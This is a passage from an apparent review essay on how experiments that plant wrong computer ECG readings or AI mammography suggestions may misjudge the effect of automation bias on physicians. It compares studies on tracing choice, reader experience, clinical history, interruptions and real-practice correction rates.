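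This selection probably makes correct computer readings look more helpful than they would on everyday tracings, because readers are less likely to think of a rare diagnosis themselves. Cruz, Edwards and colleagues (2012) tested 132 emergency doctors in Sydney for *The effect of clinical history on accuracy of electrocardiograph interpretation among doctors*. They did best on STEMI and ventricular tachycardia, and worst on the Brugada pattern and a long QT interval (a delay in the ventricles' electrical recovery). Rare diagnoses can also hide the harm done by wrong computer readings. This happened in Madrid, where almost nobody could read two of the tracings the computer misread, even without seeing its error.

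The choice of tracings also affects which kind of error a study tests. In the Madrid study, the software had missed the main diagnosis on all six misread tracings. In practice, software more often reports an abnormality that isn't there, according to the Japanese *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*. Missed diagnoses are perhaps more dangerous, though. The document warns that they can be serious, and describes patients whose atrial fibrillation went untreated for many years because the software had printed "normal sinus rhythm".

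Real errors also tend to occur together. Shah and Rubin found other major errors on 137 of the 254 tracings (54%) whose rhythm the software had misread. A planted statement with a single wrong diagnosis is simpler. It is hard to say which does more harm, because a report with several errors gives readers more wrong statements to accept but also more chances to notice a problem.

### A machine that is wrong half the time

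Half of the computer statements were wrong in both the Brno and Madrid experiments. Readers who notice this may distrust every statement, which would make the harm from wrong statements and the benefit from correct ones look smaller than with a more accurate program. But the Brno fellows received no feedback, so they could notice only the errors they recognised, and the weakest readers would have noticed the fewest.

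In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) built up trust before introducing errors. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings, correct suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Gap in points |
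|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The gap for inexperienced radiologists is almost the same as the 59-point gap for the Brno fellows outside cardiology, whose "computer" was wrong more often and did not start with a run of correct answers. The tasks are too different to conclude firmly from this similarity that trust matters little. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories are hard to tell apart, so a wrong category is probably easier to believe than a wrong ECG diagnosis.

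Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot isolate their effect. It also had no unaided ratings, so the gaps again combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats results from trials that lack the necessary comparison as a source of hypotheses, which seems right here.

The inexperienced radiologists trusted the system, giving its accuracy a median score of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. The system was right on 38 of the 50 mammograms, or 76%.

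Frequent AI errors do not reliably make readers more cautious. In *Automation bias in action*, a pilot study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), a real AI system was wrong on 28 of 60 mammograms. On the cancers it missed, the median sensitivity of ten experienced readers still fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

Doctors who use the same software for years can also learn which of its statements to distrust. In the reports that they changed, the Cedars-Sinai physicians deleted 58.2% of the pacemaker statements but only 4.9% of the sinus rhythm statements. If experimenters spread errors evenly over all diagnoses, readers have no such pattern to learn. The results may then overstate the harm from statements that doctors know to be unreliable and understate the harm from those they usually trust.

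### How believable the planted errors are

The software's own errors usually have some basis in the tracing. In the Swedish primary care study, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, extra heartbeats made the rhythm irregular in 53% of the false diagnoses. An irregular rhythm is one of the main signs of atrial fibrillation, so a hurried doctor could easily make the same mistake. In another case, the patient moved a leg, and the software labeled the resulting waves atrial flutter.

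Physicians can more easily reject a planted error that has no basis in the tracing, so planted errors would seem less harmful than the computer's real errors unless experimenters plant many of them on easy tracings. Physicians read more of those tracings correctly on their own, which leaves more correct answers that a wrong computer reading could change.

The Minnesota trial offers a little evidence that real software errors are harder to reject than planted ones. The software misstated the rhythm on two of the trial's tracings, and the Swedish paper reports that only 24% of the physicians corrected one and 10% corrected the other. The Brno fellows rejected 58% to 69% of the planted errors. The Minnesota figures come from only two tracings, however, and the physicians might have misread both without the computer.

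Experimenters could check how believable their errors are by counting how often unaided readers make the same mistakes. If hardly any unaided readers give the planted diagnosis, it is probably too far-fetched. In Pittsburgh, where the computer itself had made the errors, unaided residents made the same mistakes 34.6% of the time. Novotny and colleagues do not report this figure for Brno.

In *Impact of a clinical scenario on accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation*, Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999) wrote misleading patient histories to go with ten tracings. Each history suggested the most plausible alternative to the correct diagnosis. The same rule would suit experiments that use deliberately wrong computer readings.

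### Few tracings, however many readers

An experiment needs more tracings, not just more readers, to show whether its result holds for other tracings. Adding readers only gives a better estimate of how a wrong computer reading affects interpretation of the tracings tested. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* used one tracing, a limitation Southern and Arnsten acknowledge, so its results can't be used to estimate how much the effect varies from one tracing to the next.

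The Madrid results show how much the choice of tracings matters. The usual confidence interval holds the 12 tracings fixed and measures only how the result would vary with other physicians. One can estimate how it would vary with other, similar tracings by treating the six changes in accuracy in each half of the set, one per tracing, as a sample.

| Madrid physicians | Estimate | 95% interval, same tracings | 95% interval, other similar tracings |
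|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of wrong statements | 14.7 | 8 to 21 | 4 to 26 |
| Benefit of correct statements | 8.1 | 1 to 15 | −7 to 23 |

The harm remains above zero, but the benefit might not appear with six other tracings. Testing ten times as many physicians would narrow the last interval for harm only to about 6 to 23 points. These rough calculations assume that the tracings are typical of some larger group, which is doubtful because teachers picked them for a course. Using few tracings makes the result look more certain than it is, though it does not bias the result in either direction.

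Other ECG studies confirm that the choice of tracings can matter as much as the choice of readers. In *Clinically contextualised ECG interpretation*, Viljoen, Millar and colleagues (2021) gave 176 medical students and residents 25 tracings, first alone and then with a short case history. With the history, junior students' accuracy rose from 44.8% to 85.1% on pericarditis but stayed at 82.1% on right bundle branch block. A study that used only one of these tracings would have found either a large effect or none.

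### Reading the same set again

In studies where the aided reading came last, such as the one by Kashou and colleagues, practice may account for part of the computer's apparent benefit. The effect of practice is probably small as long as readers get no feedback. Participants in Viljoen's study answered the same questions about the same tracings twice in one sitting. On the 12 rhythm disorders, the junior students scored 72.8% the first time and 73.5% the second, even though they had the case histories the second time. The Sydney doctors read three sets of ten tracings in an hour, with the same ten diagnoses in each set, and scored 53%, 53% and 50%. Tiredness may have hidden some improvement in both studies.

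Longer experiments leave more room for learning. The Brno fellows went on treating patients and reading ECGs during the four weeks between rounds.

### Junior volunteers

The Brno fellows were in their third year of training on average, while the physicians who signed the reports at Cedars-Sinai had graduated an average of 24 years earlier. Trainees have more to gain from a correct computer reading, so experiments with trainees probably overstate the benefit for specialists.

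These experiments probably also overstate the harm for specialists. In the study by Hatala and colleagues, a misleading history reduced accuracy by 5% among cardiologists, 25% among residents and 19% among final-year students. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment also did much better than their colleagues when given wrong suggestions, although fewer than half of their ratings were correct. The Sydney study did not find that senior doctors were less affected, but most of them were still training as specialists.

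A junior doctor or a family physician is often the first to see the printout, and for them trainees are a reasonable stand-in.

It is hard to say how volunteers differ from their colleagues. Only 43% of the doctors Cruz and colleagues invited took part. Keen volunteers may read ECGs better than average and check the computer's statements more carefully, which would make wrong readings look less harmful than they are. But the doctors in Madrid had signed up for an ECG course, perhaps because they felt unsure of their skills.

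### No patient and no history

A doctor usually knows why a patient needed an ECG. Cruz and colleagues tested the effect of this knowledge much as others have tested computer statements, by giving a helpful history with some tracings, a misleading one with others and none with the rest. Helpful histories raised scores by 42% and misleading ones lowered them by 34%, both in relative terms. Senior doctors scored about 6.3 out of 10 with no history, so they would score about 8.9 with a helpful one and 4.1 with a misleading one. A misleading history would therefore lower their scores by about 21 percentage points, more than wrong computer statements did among physicians in Pittsburgh, Madrid or Brno.

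The true effect of history may be smaller than Cruz and colleagues found, because they wrote the histories to point clearly one way or the other. Each tracing also apparently came with the same kind of history for every doctor, so the tracings with misleading histories may have been harder. Davies, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the effect of clinical history before electrocardiogram interpretation on the visual*, had 31 people trained in ECG reading interpret nine tracings both with and without a history, and found no overall difference in accuracy (p = 0.72).

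A patient's history can help a doctor reject a wrong computer reading, because it usually points towards the correct diagnosis and the software doesn't have it. Tests that leave out the history therefore probably overstate the harm. The exception is when the symptoms happen to fit the false diagnosis, as when the software reports an infarct in a patient whose chest pain comes from pericarditis. Often the history neither helps nor misleads the doctor. Of the Swedish patients whose ECGs the software wrongly read as atrial fibrillation or flutter, 49% had come for a routine visit and only 3% because of palpitations.

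A wrong diagnosis can still mislead doctors when the patient is in the room. In the randomised trial *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, medical students and physicians questioned a simulated patient who was having a heart attack. Those given a wrong diagnosis beforehand were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis themselves, and the earlier diagnosis also influenced how they took the history. A doctor who believes a wrong computer reading may never ask the question that would reveal the error.

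Doctors in practice can often compare an ECG with an older tracing. If last year's ECG shows the same raised ST segments, a printed "acute infarct" is less convincing. Because the experiments lacked old tracings, they probably overstate the harm from wrong computer readings, but they provide no estimate of how much.

### No interruptions and no consequences

The Brno fellows had no time limit, while emergency physicians are interrupted 5 to 15 times an hour. In *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, Soares, Price and colleagues asked 35 emergency physicians to watch videos of patient presentations. Every minute, the researchers interrupted them with a task, often reading an ECG, and gave them 15 seconds to complete it. The physicians were 89% accurate in judging whether these ECGs showed a STEMI, compared with 91% when they read a similar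 set without interruptions (p = 0.21).

Interruptions did seem to matter when physicians were unsure. Low confidence was associated with lower accuracy in the interrupted readings but not in the uninterrupted ones (p = 0.02 for the difference). Physicians always read the uninterrupted set second, so practice may have contributed to the difference, and the trial did not compare readings with and without computer statements. Still, an unsure physician with 15 seconds to decide has an obvious reason to accept the printed diagnosis. Experiments in quiet rooms therefore probably understate the harm of wrong computer readings on difficult tracings.

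Mistakes in a test harm no patients, so readers may feel less accountable than they do in practice. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that people rely less on automated advice when they feel accountable for their decisions. If so, tests overstate the harm from wrong computer readings. But responsibility for a real patient can also make a doctor afraid to overrule a printed "STEMI".

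### False diagnoses that physicians left uncorrected

Records from practice show how physicians read electrocardiograms when there are patients, interruptions and consequences. In the Swedish study, physicians accepted 36 (47%) of the 77 false computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or flutter for which their own reading was on record. That rate is between the 31% to 42% agreement with planted errors in Brno and the 68% agreement with the machine's own errors in Pittsburgh.

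The resemblance only weakly supports the experiments, because some of the Swedish physicians would have made the same mistake unaided. If such mistakes account for about half of the agreement, as in Pittsburgh, the software misled physicians in about 18 of the 36 cases, but no unaided readings exist to check this. The study also included only tracings on which the software had reported atrial fibrillation or flutter, which excluded any cases the software had missed.

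Hospital studies have found lower shares of uncorrected errors. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, identified 382 patients whom the software had wrongly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. The physician who ordered the ECG failed to correct the error in 92 of them (24%), and 39 patients (10%) received inappropriate treatment. The Swedish paper puts the share whose management changed at 42%, which appears to be 39 of the 92 uncorrected cases rather than of all 382 patients. It also cites Bae, Lee and colleagues (2012), *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, for a correction rate of 85%, which leaves 15% uncorrected.

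The shares of 15%, 24% and 47% cover such a wide range that the Brno results were almost certain to resemble at least one of them. The hospital physicians may have been better at reading electrocardiograms, or their software's errors may have been easier to spot.

In practice, physicians also have later chances to correct a mistake, which an experiment that stops at the first reading misses. The Swedish physicians asked a cardiologist about nine of the tracings, and the cardiologist corrected the diagnosis every time. Of the 12 patients who wrongly received anticoagulants, five later got a correct diagnosis, and the records showed no major bleeding among the 12.

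### What physicians changed at Cedars-Sinai

Physicians at Cedars-Sinai changed 31.3% of reports. The Brno fellows' rate would be close to this if their answers were counted the same way. Cardiology fellows rejected 40% of all statements (about 10% of the correct ones and 69% of the wrong ones), and the other fellows rejected 35%.

But physicians who behave very differently can change the same share of reports. They would change 31% if the software were wrong 31% of the time and they caught every error. They would also change 31% if the software were wrong about 36% of the time and they behaved like the Brno cardiology fellows, who accepted almost a third of the errors. Without a reference diagnosis for each tracing, the records are consistent with both cases.

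Less experienced physicians changed fewer reports, which fits the mammography experiment, where inexperienced readers deferred more. But physicians with more than 36 years' experience changed 28.4% of reports, compared with 41.5% among mid-career physicians. Eight physicians supplied 80,000 of the reports, about half the total, so the habits of a few people could account for much of the difference. Chiu and colleagues also excluded physicians who changed almost every report.

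The physicians removed terms related to ischaemia 7,290 times and added them 869 times. The software may report too much ischaemia, as one would expect from the Japanese document. Or the physicians may have checked the printed findings more carefully than they looked for missing ones, which would be an error of omission. Someone would have to read the same tracings without the printout to find out which explanation is right.
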